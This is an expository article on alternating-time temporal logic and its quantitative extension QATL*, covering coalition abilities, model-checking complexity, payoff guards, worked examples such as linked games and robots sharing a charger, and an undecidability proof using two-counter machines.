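# Logics for what groups of agents can achieve in games with payoffs

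## Games over time and the logic of ability

Logics of strategic ability are formal languages for stating what agents can bring about, alone or together. An agent may be a person, a robot, a program or a firm, and a typical statement is that two robots can reach their charging station whatever a third one does. Computer scientists developed these logics to check open systems, whose behaviour depends partly on surroundings outside the designer's control. The best known is alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gives the full account, following a conference version in 1997. Game theorists study much the same situations but focus on how much each player stands to gain and which outcomes the players prefer. Logics for games with payoffs combine the two, so a single formula can require a group to reach its goal with money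 left over.

### A game with two states

A concurrent game model has a set of agents, a set of states and, for each agent at each state, a set of available actions. In every round, all agents choose their actions simultaneously, and these choices together form a joint action. A transition function maps the current state and the joint action to exactly one next state. Atomic propositions, such as "safe" or "finished", are true or false at each state.

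For example, suppose a lamp has two switches, one for agent 1 and one for agent 2. The model has two states, dark and lit, and the proposition *lit* is true only in the second. In each round, each agent sets its switch to up or down. The next state is lit if the switches match and dark if they differ. It doesn't depend on the current state, although in most models it does.

A play is an infinite run of the game. If the agents start in the dark and choose (up, up), then (up, down), then (down, down), the play begins dark, lit, dark, lit. A history is any finite beginning of a play. A strategy is a rule that tells an agent what to do after each history it may face. A starting state and one strategy for each agent determine a single play. If only some of the agents have chosen strategies, many plays remain possible, one for every way the others might act.

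Strategies differ in how much of the history they use:

- A memoryless strategy uses only the current position. Agent 1 has just four of these in the lamp game, since it must pick one of two actions at each of two states.
- A finite-memory strategy uses a fixed finite memory. It amounts to a small machine that reads each new state, updates its memory and outputs an action. "Alternate between up and down" needs a memory with two values.
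- A perfect-recall strategy may use the whole history, however long.

*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) points out that if every agent follows a finite-memory strategy, the play eventually repeats in a loop. The paper also notes that the usual definition of a history records only the states, not the agents' joint actions. In the lamp game, the states show whether the switches matched but not which way they pointed, so recording the joint actions as well gives the agents more information.

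All of this assumes that every agent sees the full current state. Alur and colleagues showed that when agents have only partial information, no algorithm can decide in general whether an ATL formula is true.

### Objectives and what a coalition can force

An objective is a condition on plays. The logics build objectives from propositions, the connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"), and four temporal operators. The last column below evaluates each operator on the play that repeats dark, lit forever.

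| Formula | Meaning | On the alternating play |
|---|---|---|
| X *lit* | lit at the next state | true |
| G *lit* | lit now and at every later state | false |
| F *lit* | lit now or at some later state | true |
| ¬*lit* U *lit* | lit at some point, and dark at every state before it | true |

The operators can be combined. GF *lit* means that the lamp is lit infinitely often, which is true of the alternating play. FG *lit* means that from some point on the lamp stays lit, which is false of that play.

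A coalition is any set of agents that choose their strategies together, and the remaining agents are its opponents. For a coalition C and an objective γ, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is true at a state if C has a joint strategy that makes γ true on every play from that state, whatever the opponents do. If C contains all the agents, the formula means that some play from that state satisfies γ, and if C is empty, it means that every play does.

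Alur and colleagues illustrate the gain in precision with a computer in which several processors share memory. Engineers wanted to ensure that no processor *a* is permanently blocked from a memory cell. Older temporal logics could express only that all the processors, acting together, can let *a* read the cell. The formula ⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩F *read* means that *a* can eventually read the cell no matter what the other processors do.

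In the formula, "there is a strategy for C" comes before "for every reply", so the coalition must commit to one strategy that succeeds against every reply, even from opponents who know the strategy in advance. This is a worst-case guarantee that doesn't depend on what the opponents want or how they are likely to act.

Reversing the order of the quantifiers gives a much weaker claim. For every strategy of agent 2, some strategy of agent 1 lights the lamp in the next round, namely the one that sets the same switch position. But agent 1 cannot pick it without knowing what agent 2 will do. Whichever position agent 1 commits to, agent 2 may play the other, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X *lit* is false.

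This is the game of matching pennies, in which two players each lay down a coin and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Whatever position agent 2 chooses, agent 1 may choose the same one, so ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬*lit* is false too. More time does not help either agent. Starting with the light off, agent 1 cannot force F *lit*, because agent 2's switch may differ from its own in every round, and agent 2 cannot force G ¬*lit*, because the switches may match in the first round. The agents do not randomize their choices here. Together, they can force either outcome.

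Hence the opponents may be unable to force ¬γ even when C cannot force γ. Laroussinie (2010), in a survey of these logics, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where neither player can force a win or prevent a defeat. But if C can force γ, the opponents cannot force ¬γ, since the two strategies used together would produce a play on which γ was both true and false.

The gap comes from simultaneous moves. In a turn-based game, where only one agent has a choice at each state, either one side can force a given objective built from these operators or the other side can prevent it. Letting one agent react to another's move within the same step can also close the gap. Alur and colleagues compare two models in which one process sets a variable *x* and its environment sets a variable *y*. In the first, the environment chooses *y* independently; in the second, it may let *y* depend on the value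 *x* is taking in that same step. The two models have the same plays, but only in the second can the environment keep *x* and *y* equal forever, so the set of possible plays does not determine what each agent can achieve.

### ATL and ATL*

The logic comes in two sizes. In ATL every temporal operator stands directly behind an ability operator, so its formulas follow the pattern

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U φ)

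where p is any atomic proposition and F φ abbreviates "true U φ". ATL* lifts the restriction: behind ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ may stand any combination of temporal operators and connectives. One of the examples in the 2002 article is a requirement that an agent can ensure that either requests stop at some point or grants keep coming forever. That is a single objective with several temporal parts, and no ATL formula is equivalent to it.

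The larger logic also needs better strategies. Suppose both agents of the lamp game start in the dark and want the lamp to be lit at some point and, later, to stay dark for good:

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(F *lit* ∧ FG ¬*lit*)

No memoryless strategy achieves this. If the agents differ whenever the lamp is off, it never comes on. If they match whenever it is off, the lamp either stays on forever once lit or comes on again every time it goes out. With one bit of memory, the agents can succeed by matching in the first round and differing in every later round.

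For ATL, memoryless strategies suffice. A coalition that can force F *goal* can choose at each state an action that brings it closer to the goal against the worst reply, and its distance from the goal depends only on the state. For ATL*, Alur and colleagues observe that finite memory is enough on any finite model, so perfect recall adds nothing there. Finite memory is not enough for many objectives that involve payoffs.

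### Model checking and what it costs

Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a formula is true in a given game. For ATL the algorithm is short. Let Pre(C, S) be the set of states at which C has a joint action that leads into the set S whatever the opponents do. To find where ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F *goal* is true, the algorithm starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds Pre(C, S), where S is the set collected so far, until nothing new appears. For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G *safe*, it starts with the safe states and keeps deleting those from which C cannot be sure of staying inside the remaining set. In the lamp game, Pre({1,2}, {lit}) contains both states, while Pre({1}, {lit}) is empty. The search for ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F *lit* therefore adds no states, and the formula is true only in the lit state.

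Theorists grade such problems by how the effort grows with the size of the input:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input size.
- NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate that one can check in polynomial time. A simple strategy can often serve as the certificate for "the coalition can do it".
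- coNP is the mirror image, with a checkable certificate for every "no".
- PSPACE puts a polynomial limit on memory and leaves the running time open.
- 2EXPTIME allows a number of steps that is doubly exponential, of the form 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5 that is about 4.3 billion; for n = 10 it is a number with 309 digits.

P is contained in both NP and coNP, which are both contained in PSPACE, which is contained in 2EXPTIME. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so it is among the hardest problems in the class.

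Model checking is P-complete for ATL and 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL*. The ATL algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the formula times the number of transitions in the model. For ATL*, the standard method turns the objective into an automaton that recognises the plays satisfying it, and the size of this automaton may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The hardness comes from the formula, since the ATL* problem is also P-complete when the formula's length stays below a fixed bound.

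The polynomial bound makes model checking look a little easier than it is, however, because it is measured against a model with all its states and transitions written out. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions at every state. Engineers seldom write out the states. They describe a system by variables, and thirty on-off variables give more than a billion states. Measured against such a compact description, ATL model checking is complete for single exponential time. Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge proved this result, and *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) starts from it.

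*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents an ATL\* checker that handled a test model of over 3 million states in under an hour and a half when plays end after finitely many rounds. With infinite plays, it took 21 seconds on a benchmark of 257 states on which an earlier tool ran for about 17 hours. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes simple rule-based strategies and only those that a model checker certifies are accepted. The method achieved 92% accuracy on games of up to 50 states and coalitions of up to 11 agents.

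### Naming strategies

In ATL* a strategy never has a name. It exists only inside ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, and a further ability operator within the formula starts afresh, so one cannot hold a strategy fixed and compare it with another. Strategy Logic removes this limit. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman devised it for two players taking turns, and Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended it to any number of agents moving at once. It has variables for strategies, with ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ for "there is a strategy x", ⟦x⟧ for "for every strategy x", and (a, x) for "agent a follows x". An example from the lamp game is

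⟨⟨x⟩⟩(1, x)(2, x) X ¬*lit*

which means that some single strategy, followed by both agents, makes the lamp dark in the next round. It is false, because agents who follow the same rule set their switches the same way, although ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X ¬*lit* is true. Named strategies also make it possible to define Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone, and which ATL* cannot express. The price is steep. Model checking remains decidable, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the right answer, but no fixed stack of exponentials bounds its running time; Pshenitsyn (2026), in *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic*, gives the exact class as TOWER-complete. Mogavero and colleagues found a fragment, limited to one temporal goal at a time, that still contains ATL* and costs no more than it does.

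### Payoffs

So far nobody in the lamp game gains or loses anything. A payoff is a number that an agent receives for a joint action, and a one-shot game is simply a table of such numbers. Suppose the agents play a single round for these payoffs, agent 1's first in each cell:

| | Agent 2: up | Agent 2: down |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: up** | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Agent 1: down** | 1, 0 | 2, 3 |

Agent 1 can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by playing down, since its worst payoff is 1 if it plays down and 0 if it plays up. Agent 2 can hold agent 1 to at most 2 by playing down. It cannot guarantee a lower limit, because playing up would let agent 1 get 3.

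There is a gap between the 1 and the 2, as in matching pennies. Agent 1 cannot force a payoff of at least 2, and agent 2 cannot force one below 2. The threshold turns a question about amounts into one about ability, with the same quantifiers in the same order.

The calculation did not use agent 2's payoffs. Agent 2 earns more with down than with up whichever action agent 1 takes, so if agent 1 could rely on agent 2's self-interest, agent 1 would play down and receive 2. The guarantee of 1 holds even if agent 2 is willing to lower its own payoff. Whether this caution is useful depends on the opponent, but ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ is always evaluated against the worst case.

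*Combining quantitative and qualitative reasoning in concurrent multi-player games* (Bulling and Goranko, 2021) describes a concurrent game model as a collection of such one-shot games, one at each state. The outcome of a joint action is the next game to play, and there are no payoffs. The paper's logic, QATL*, adds payoffs so that it can handle both qualitative objectives, which concern the states a play visits and their order, and quantitative objectives, which concern payoffs, such as a total or an average reaching a threshold.

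Bulling and Goranko identify memory as the main technical difference between qualitative and quantitative objectives. To pursue a qualitative objective on a finite model, an agent needs to remember only which parts of a finite pattern are complete, as with the single bit in the lamp game. A total depends on every payment so far, which the current state may not show. If the two agents want to light the lamp only after agent 1 has earned 1,000 units at one unit per dark round, they have to count to 1,000, even though the game has just two states. Including the totals in the position makes the strategy technically memoryless, but the number of positions may then be infinite. Averages over an infinite play pose a further difficulty, since no finite history determines them.

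Some goals can't be achieved with any finite memory. Suppose an opponent runs up a debt for an agent, one unit per round, for as many rounds as it likes. When the opponent stops, the agent repays one unit per round and must stop at exactly zero. An agent with perfect recall can do this by counting the rounds. But an agent whose memory has only n values will have the same memory value after two of the first n + 1 possible debts. It will then repay the same amount for both, so it misses zero for at least one of them.

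## Adding payoffs to the game and to the formulas

*How to Be Both Rich and Happy* (Bulling and Goranko, 2013) proposed a model in which every joint action gives each agent a payoff, which may be negative, and moves the game to the next state, where the agents face another table of payoffs. Bulling and Goranko's later article gives the full definitions and the two worked examples below.

### Payoffs, guards and configurations

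The model is a concurrent game model with two additional parts. The first is a payoff function, which assigns an integer to each agent for every state and joint action. An agent's accumulated utility is its initial utility plus the sum of its payoffs so far. Utility may stand for money, points, fuel or energy.

The second part is a set of guards, which are conditions that an agent's accumulated utility must meet for an action to be available to that agent. For example, a customer may be able to choose "buy" only with at least 10 units. A guard depends only on the state and the agent's own utility. The guards must leave each agent at least one action in every state, whatever its utility, so that play can always continue.

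Guards make what an agent can do next depend on its past gains and losses. Without them, payoffs would only record the play. If all payoffs are zero and every guard is always true, the result is an ordinary concurrent game model. A model with only one state is a repeated game of the kind that game theorists have long studied.

Guards and formulas use the same language of arithmetic constraints. The variable v_a stands for agent a's current accumulated utility. A constraint compares two sums of such variables and fixed integers using <, ≤, =, ≥ or >, as in v_a ≥ 10 or v_a + v_b > v_c. Constraints can be combined with "not", "and" and "or". The language has no subtraction, but v_a − v_b > 3 can be written as v_a > v_b + 3. A constraint cannot multiply one agent's utility by another's.

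A configuration consists of the current state and every agent's accumulated utility. When the agents take a joint action whose guards all hold, the transition function determines the next state, and each agent's payoff is added to its utility. The configuration graph contains every configuration reachable in this way from the initial one.

This graph is usually infinite even when the model is small. If two agents stay in a state s and earn 2 units each per round, they pass through (s, 0, 0), (s, 2, 2), (s, 4, 4) and so on without repeating a configuration. The ATL algorithm, which adds or deletes states until nothing changes, may then never finish. For the full framework, no model-checking algorithm exists.

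### Three linked games

The first example has two players, I and II, and three states, each with a different game. In every state, both players choose between C ("cooperate") and D ("defect"). Player I's action and payoff are listed first.

| Joint action | s1: Prisoner's Dilemma | s2: Battle of the Sexes | s3: Coordination Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2, 2 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| C, D | −3, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, −1 |
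| D, C | 3, −3 | −1, −2 | −1, −1 |
| D, D | −1, −1 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In a Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make the same choice but usually disagree about which one. With the payoffs here, player I prefers (C, C) and player II is indifferent between the two matching outcomes. In the Coordination Game, the payoffs depend only on whether the choices match.

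The play stays at s1 as long as both players cooperate. It moves to s2 if both defect and to s3 if their choices differ. At s2 and s3, it stays as long as the choices differ. If the choices match at s3, it moves to s2.

The guards depend on how well a player has done so far:

- A player with positive utility may choose either action.
- A player with exactly zero must play C.
- A player with negative utility must choose an action whose worst possible payoff in the current game is as high as possible.

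The third rule forces a player in debt to defect at s1, where the worst payoff is −1 for D and −3 for C. At s2 it forces player I to play C and player II to play D. At s3 the worst payoff is −1 either way, so a player in debt still has a choice.

Suppose both players start at s1 with zero units. They must cooperate, which takes them to (s1, 2, 2). If both then defect, they lose one unit each and move to (s2, 1, 1). There player I plays D and player II plays C, so player I loses 1 unit, player II loses 2, and they move to (s2, 0, −1).

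Player I now has zero and must play C, while player II is in debt and must play D. The payoffs are 0 and 2, so the next configuration is (s2, 0, 1). Player II can now choose either action, but if it keeps playing D, the play continues with (s2, 0, 3), (s2, 0, 5) and so on. Player I earns nothing, so it stays at zero and has to keep playing C. Player II could change this at any time by playing C, which would give player I 4 units, but it does not have to. Player II controls the rest of the play only because player I's total is too low for it to use its other action.

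### Three robots and one charger

In the second example, utility stands for energy. Three robots, a, b and c, start at their base with empty batteries and have to reach a goal and return. At base, each robot can recharge (R), do nothing (N) or set off for the goal (G). At the goal, it can do nothing or head back to base (B). The rules are as follows:

- The team has one charger, which gives 2 units per round to a single robot or 1 unit each to two robots. If all three plug in, it gives them nothing.
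- The team moves between base and goal only if at least two robots take the necessary action, and the trip uses 3 units of energy. If all three act, each loses 1 unit. If only two act, each loses 2 and the spare unit goes to the third robot.
- A robot that tries to make the trip alone loses 1 unit, and the team stays where it is.
- A robot can recharge only if it has at most 2 units. To set off or head back, it needs at least 2. Doing nothing is always possible.

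No battery can fall below zero, because only G and B use energy, each uses at most 2 units, and a robot can choose them only if it has at least 2.

If all three robots work, they can recharge in pairs until they have (3, 3, 2), let c charge alone to reach (3, 3, 4), and travel together. They arrive at the goal with (2, 2, 3) and return with (1, 1, 2).

Bulling and Goranko then suppose that robot a breaks down after the first round and does nothing from then on. The table compares two plans for b and c. Each triple gives the actions of a, b and c in that order, followed by their energy levels at the end of the round.

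| Round | Failed plan | Energy | Better plan | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RRN | 1, 1, 0 | RRN | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | NRR | 1, 2, 1 | NRR | 1, 2, 1 |
| 3 | NRR | 1, 3, 2 | NRR | 1, 3, 2 |
| 4 | NNR | 1, 3, 4 | NGR | 1, 2, 4 |
| 5 | NGG | 2, 1, 2 (at goal) | NRN | 1, 4, 4 |
| 6 | NNB | 2, 1, 1 (at goal) | NGG | 2, 2, 2 (at goal) |
| 7 | NNN | 2, 1, 1 (at goal) | NBB | 3, 0, 0 (at base) |

In the failed plan, b leaves base with 3 units and arrives with 1, which is too little to start the return trip. Robot c tries alone, loses a unit and then also has too little. The team stays at the goal forever.

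The failed plan in the table corrects some misprints. In the journal article, b recharges at 3 units, which b's guard rules out, and the team reaches the goal with (2, 2, 1). The last attempt to return is then printed as NNB, although the energy levels change to (2, 1, 1). Since b loses the unit, the triple should be NBN; c has only 1 unit and could not choose B anyway. In the lecture slides *How to be both rich and happy?* (Goranko, 2024), the team arrives with (2, 1, 2), so NNB is correct there. The slides still show b recharging at 3 units in round 4, where the energy levels require b to do nothing.

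The better plan works because of an odd move in round 4. Robot b has 3 units, too many to recharge and too few for the round trip. It sets off alone, although the attempt is bound to fail, and loses a unit. It then has 2 units and can charge to 4.

Once a has broken down, b and c cannot avoid some waste of this kind. After round 1, they have 1 unit between them. While a does nothing, every recharge adds 2 units to their combined energy, whether one of them plugs in or both do. They need 4 units each, a total of 8, but their total stays odd until one of them wastes a unit. If a had been idle from the start, b and c could each have charged alone twice, with no waste.

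The two robots cannot bring any energy back. They can recharge only when they have 2 units or less, and they gain at most 2 units at a time, so they can recharge to at most 4. Each robot uses 2 units on each leg of the trip. They therefore leave with at most 4, reach the goal with at most 2 and return with nothing. If robot a started working again at the goal, all three could head back together, using 1 unit each, and reach base with (1, 1, 1).

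Robot a gains 1 unit on each leg without doing anything. If b and c keep making the round trip, a gains 2 units every time, so even this two-state model has an infinite configuration graph.

### The formulas of QATL*

QATL* extends the grammar of ATL* by one item, the arithmetic constraint, written *ac* below:

φ ::= p | *ac* | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ

γ ::= φ | ¬γ | γ ∧ γ | X γ | G γ | γ U γ

The formulas φ are true or false at a configuration, and the objectives γ are true or false of a play. An atomic proposition p is true at a configuration if p is true at the configuration's state. A constraint is true if the current utilities satisfy it. The temporal operators and connectives work as they do in ATL*.

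Bulling and Goranko extend the ability operator with two classes of strategies, one for the proponents, who are the members of C, and one for the opponents. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩γ is true at a configuration if C has a joint strategy from the first class such that, for every joint strategy of the opponents from the second class, the resulting play satisfies γ. All strategies must respect the guards. Unless stated otherwise, both classes contain every strategy.

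Bulling and Goranko give these examples:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G (v_a > 0) | a can keep its utility positive forever |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(*happy* U v_a ≥ 1,000,000) | a can stay happy until it becomes a millionaire |
| ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩((v_a + v_b > v_c) U G *safe*) | a and b can keep their combined utility above c's until the system enters a safe region for good |

The second formula requires a to reach the million eventually, but not to be happy from then on. To require lasting happiness as well, one would write ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(G *happy* ∧ F v_a ≥ 1,000,000).

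Both conditions need to be in the scope of the same ability operator. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G *happy* ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F (v_a ≥ 1,000,000) is weaker, because a might need one strategy to stay happy and a different one to get rich. In the robot example, while a is idle, b and c can charge to 4 units each, and they can reach the goal, but they cannot be at the goal with 4 units each.

*Model-checking Quantitative Alternating-time Temporal Logic on One-counter Game Models* (2014) applies the logic to games with a single counter r. The formula ⟨⟨*Sys*⟩⟩G (r > 0) means that the system can keep the counter positive whatever its environment does. One example is a game between a vending machine's controller and the machine's environment.

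More complicated formulas put one ability operator inside another. The inner operator lets its coalition choose a new strategy, but utilities carry over from the earlier part of the play. In the game with three linked states, let p2 be true only at s2. The following formula is true at (s1, 0, 0):

⟨⟨I, II⟩⟩XXX⟨⟨II⟩⟩(G (p2 ∧ v_I = 0) ∧ F v_II > 100)

It means that the two players can together reach, in three rounds, a configuration from which player II alone can keep player I at s2 with a utility of 0 while raising its own utility above 100. The play described earlier proves this, because it reaches (s2, 0, −1) after three rounds, and player II can then raise its utility to 101 by playing D for 51 rounds.

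Another true formula, ⟨⟨I, II⟩⟩XX¬⟨⟨I⟩⟩F (v_I ≥ 0), means that in two rounds the players can reach a configuration from which player I cannot be sure of ever getting out of debt. After the first round of cooperation, player I cooperates again and player II defects, which leads to (s3, −1, 5). Player II, now an opponent, can make the two players' choices differ for five rounds, until they have −6 and 0. At zero, player II must play C. If player I also plays C, they move to s2 with −5 and 1. There player I has to play C because it is in debt, and player II can play D forever, which gives player I a payoff of 0 each round. If player I does not play C, both lose another unit, and player II, now in debt, is again free to choose at s3.

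In the robot example, the formula ⟨⟨⟩⟩G (v_a ≥ 0 ∧ v_b ≥ 0 ∧ v_c ≥ 0), which has an empty coalition, means that no battery falls below zero on any play. The formula ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F *goal* is true because b and c may refuse to move, and the same holds for each of the other robots.

Bulling and Goranko also list this formula as true when all batteries are empty:

⟨⟨b, c⟩⟩F (*goal* ∧ ⟨⟨b, c⟩⟩(v_a > 0 U (*base* ∧ v_a > 0)))

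It means that b and c can reach the goal and from there return to base, with a's energy positive throughout the return. The better plan achieves this if a is idle. But the ability operator requires b and c to succeed whatever a does, and a can prevent the return. Whenever b has 2 units and plugs in without c, a plugs in too, so b gets 1 unit instead of 2 and stops at 3. Robot b can waste a unit and try again, but a can plug in again, and by then a has 2 units. If b sets off alone once more to waste a unit, a joins it, and the team arrives at the goal with b down to 1 unit. If b and c leave together instead, b also arrives with at most 1. Either way, b can't start the return trip, c can't make it alone, and a does nothing. So the formula is false under the usual semantics. It becomes true if a's guards only ever allow N.

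The result about returning with no energy also needs careful wording. The article expresses it as

¬⟨⟨b, c⟩⟩F (*goal* ∧ ⟨⟨b, c⟩⟩F (*base* ∧ (v_b > 0 ∨ v_c > 0)))

If agent a is idle, however, b and c can return with empty batteries and then recharge, which satisfies the inner condition. To describe the moment of arrival, the formula needs "*goal* U" in place of the second F, so that the team must have energy left in the first round it is back at base.

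Bulling and Goranko name several smaller versions of the logic. QATL restricts QATL* as ATL restricts ATL*. The flat versions do not allow one ability operator inside another. A subscript 1, as in QATL*₁, marks the versions whose formulas can compare an agent's utility only with a constant, not with another agent's.

The 2013 version also had a second kind of constraint, such as w_a ≥ 3, on the value of the entire play for agent a. This value could be a long-run average or a discounted total, in which later payoffs count for less. The journal article leaves such constraints to future work, and *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) addresses the long-run average case.

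### What the players see and remember

The framework assumes that all players know the model, including everyone's payoffs and guards. They may differ in what they observe and remember during the play, so Bulling and Goranko distinguish several classes of strategies:

| Strategy | What the choice of action may depend on |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | the whole history of configurations and joint actions |
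| Configuration-based | the history of configurations |
| Local-view | the history of states and of the player's own utility |
| State-based | the history of states |
| Memoryless | the current configuration |

The unrestricted class includes well-known strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous action. State-based strategies make sense only if the guards do not depend on utility, because otherwise a player who ignored its own utility might choose an action it could not take.

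In the game with three linked states, good memory can make up for limited observation. Suppose that after one round of cooperation player I defects and player II cooperates, which leads to (s3, 5, −1). If their choices differ for the next five rounds, each player loses one unit per round and they reach (s3, 0, −6), where player I must play C. If player II knows that player I has reached zero, it can play C too and be certain of moving to s2. Player II may be able to see this directly, but it can also work it out by remembering its own payoffs, because each joint action at s1 gives it a different payoff and both players lose the same amount when their choices differ at s3. Bulling and Goranko remark that without the guard that forces C at zero, the players could go on losing at s3 forever.

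Restricting the opponents' strategies can make a false formula true. In the lamp game, where the lamp is on after a round if the two switches match, agent 1 could not force F *lit* from the dark state. If there are no payoffs and agent 2 may use only memoryless strategies, agent 2 must set its switch the same way whenever the lamp is off. Agent 1 can then play up in the first round and, if the lamp stays off, down in the second. One of these settings must match agent 2's, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F *lit* is true.

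Payoffs can undo this. If agent 2 earns one unit for every round that starts in the dark, its accumulated utility counts those rounds. A memoryless strategy may depend on utility, so agent 2 can use the count as a kind of memory and again choose a different position each time, avoiding a match forever.

With infinitely many configurations, a memoryless strategy may be an infinite list of instructions that no one could write down. Bulling and Goranko therefore define effective strategies, which choose actions using a finite set of arithmetic conditions and possibly a finite memory. For each state and memory value, the conditions for different actions must cover all cases without overlapping, and each must imply the guard of the action it selects.

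The following rules for b and c at base are an example without memory:

| Condition | b | c |
|---|---|---|
| v_b ≤ 2 | recharge | do nothing |
| v_b ≥ 3 and v_c ≤ 2 | do nothing | recharge |
| v_b ≥ 3 and v_c ≥ 3 | set off | set off |

At the goal, each robot heads back if it has at least 2 units and otherwise does nothing. If a is idle and all batteries are empty at the start, b charges from 0 to 4 in two rounds and c does the same in the next two. They then travel to the goal and back, arrive with empty batteries and start again, so each cycle takes six rounds. The same three conditions apply in every cycle, although a's energy, and therefore the configuration, is different each time.

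These rules require each robot to know both robots' energy levels, so they are not local-view strategies. A local-view strategy for b could use only the state, b's own energy, and what b remembers of both.

### Replacing states with numbers

Formulas of QATL* contain both propositions and arithmetic constraints, but the propositions are not necessary on a finite model. In the lecture *How to be both rich and happy*, Goranko (2013) explained how to replace them by adding a dummy player whose utility always equals the number of the current state.

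The construction first numbers the states. The dummy player, s, has a single action, which is always available. Its initial utility is the number of the initial state, and its payoff in each round is the number of the next state minus the number of the current one. For example, if the play goes from state 2 to state 5 and then to state 1, the dummy starts with 2, gains 3, loses 4 and ends with 1.

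In the lamp game, dark is state 0 and lit is state 1. The dummy gains one unit when the lamp comes on, loses one when it goes off, and receives nothing when the state stays the same. The proposition *lit* is then equivalent to v_s = 1, so ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F *lit* becomes ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F (v_s = 1). If a proposition is true at several states, the translation joins the corresponding equations with "or". This multiplies the formula's length by at most roughly the number of states.

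The dummy never has a choice, so it does not affect what the others can achieve, even though it counts as an opponent of every coalition that does not include it.

This version needs negative payoffs, since the play may return to a lower-numbered state. Bulling and Goranko give an alternative for models in which all payoffs are zero or more. With n states, the dummy's utility need only leave the current state's number as the remainder when divided by n. In the lamp game, the dummy now gains a unit whenever the lamp goes on or off, and the lamp is on exactly when v_s is odd. The formulas then need an additional kind of constraint to express remainders.

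The translation also works for some models with infinitely many states, provided that each proposition is true at only finitely many of them. There is no equally simple translation in the other direction. One could make every configuration a separate state and replace each arithmetic constraint with a proposition, but the model would usually be infinite.

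## Which questions about accumulated payoffs can be decided

No algorithm can decide, for every finite game with payoffs and guards and every QATL* formula, whether the formula is true in that game. Bulling and Goranko prove this by showing that such games can imitate a computer program, so checking a formula would mean predicting whether the program ever stops. Their proof depends on utilities that can go down as well as up. If no payoff is negative and the formula compares utilities only with constants, an algorithm does exist.

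### Two-counter machines

A two-counter machine is a very simple kind of computer. It has a finite program and two counters, each holding a whole number from zero upwards, with no upper limit. The program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a counter that is not zero, and choose its next instruction by testing whether a counter is zero. Boker, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Specifications with Accumulative Values*, give this example, which adds the number in counter x to counter y:

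1. If x = 0, go to line 5; otherwise go to line 2.
2. Subtract 1 from x.
3. Add 1 to y.
4. Go to line 1.
5. Halt.

If x is 2 and y is 0, the machine goes round the loop twice and halts with x at 0 and y at 2.

Two-counter machines can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, given enough instructions and a suitable coding of the data. The halting problem is to decide whether a given machine, started with both counters at zero, ever halts. As with ordinary computers, no algorithm solves this problem for all machines. Running a machine will reveal that it halts if it does, but a machine still running after a million steps may halt later or never.

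### Turning a machine into a game

Bulling and Goranko use machines with a finite set of states instead of numbered lines. In each step, a machine checks which counters are zero, changes each counter by −1, 0 or 1, and moves to its next state. The adding program then needs only two states, *s* and *end*. If x is positive in *s*, the machine subtracts 1 from x, adds 1 to y and stays in *s*. If x is zero, it moves to *end*.

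In the game, player 1's utility is the value of x and player 2's is the value of y. Each step of the machine takes four rounds, and in each round only one player has a real choice. The table shows the first step when x is 2 and y is 0.

| Round | Player | Action | Guard | Utilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | declares that x is positive | v₁ ≥ 1 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | declares that y is zero | v₂ = 0 | 2, 0 |
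| 3 | 1 | takes a payoff of −1 | none | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 2 | takes a payoff of +1 and returns the game to *s* | none | 1, 1 |

The game's state records the declarations, so in rounds 3 and 4 the players can choose only changes that the machine's program allows. In round 1, player 1 could not declare that x was zero, because the guard for that action is v₁ = 0. After eight rounds the utilities are 0 and 2. Player 1 must now declare that x is zero, and after twelve rounds the game reaches *end*, where the proposition *halt* is true.

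Each player also has an idle action that leaves the game where it is. The players can therefore stall, but they cannot make a false declaration. Now consider the formula

⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F *halt*

Both players belong to the coalition, so the formula is true if and only if some play reaches *halt*, which means that the machine can halt. The game is finite, with 19 states for each state of the machine, and a program could write it out. An algorithm that checked this formula in every such game would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

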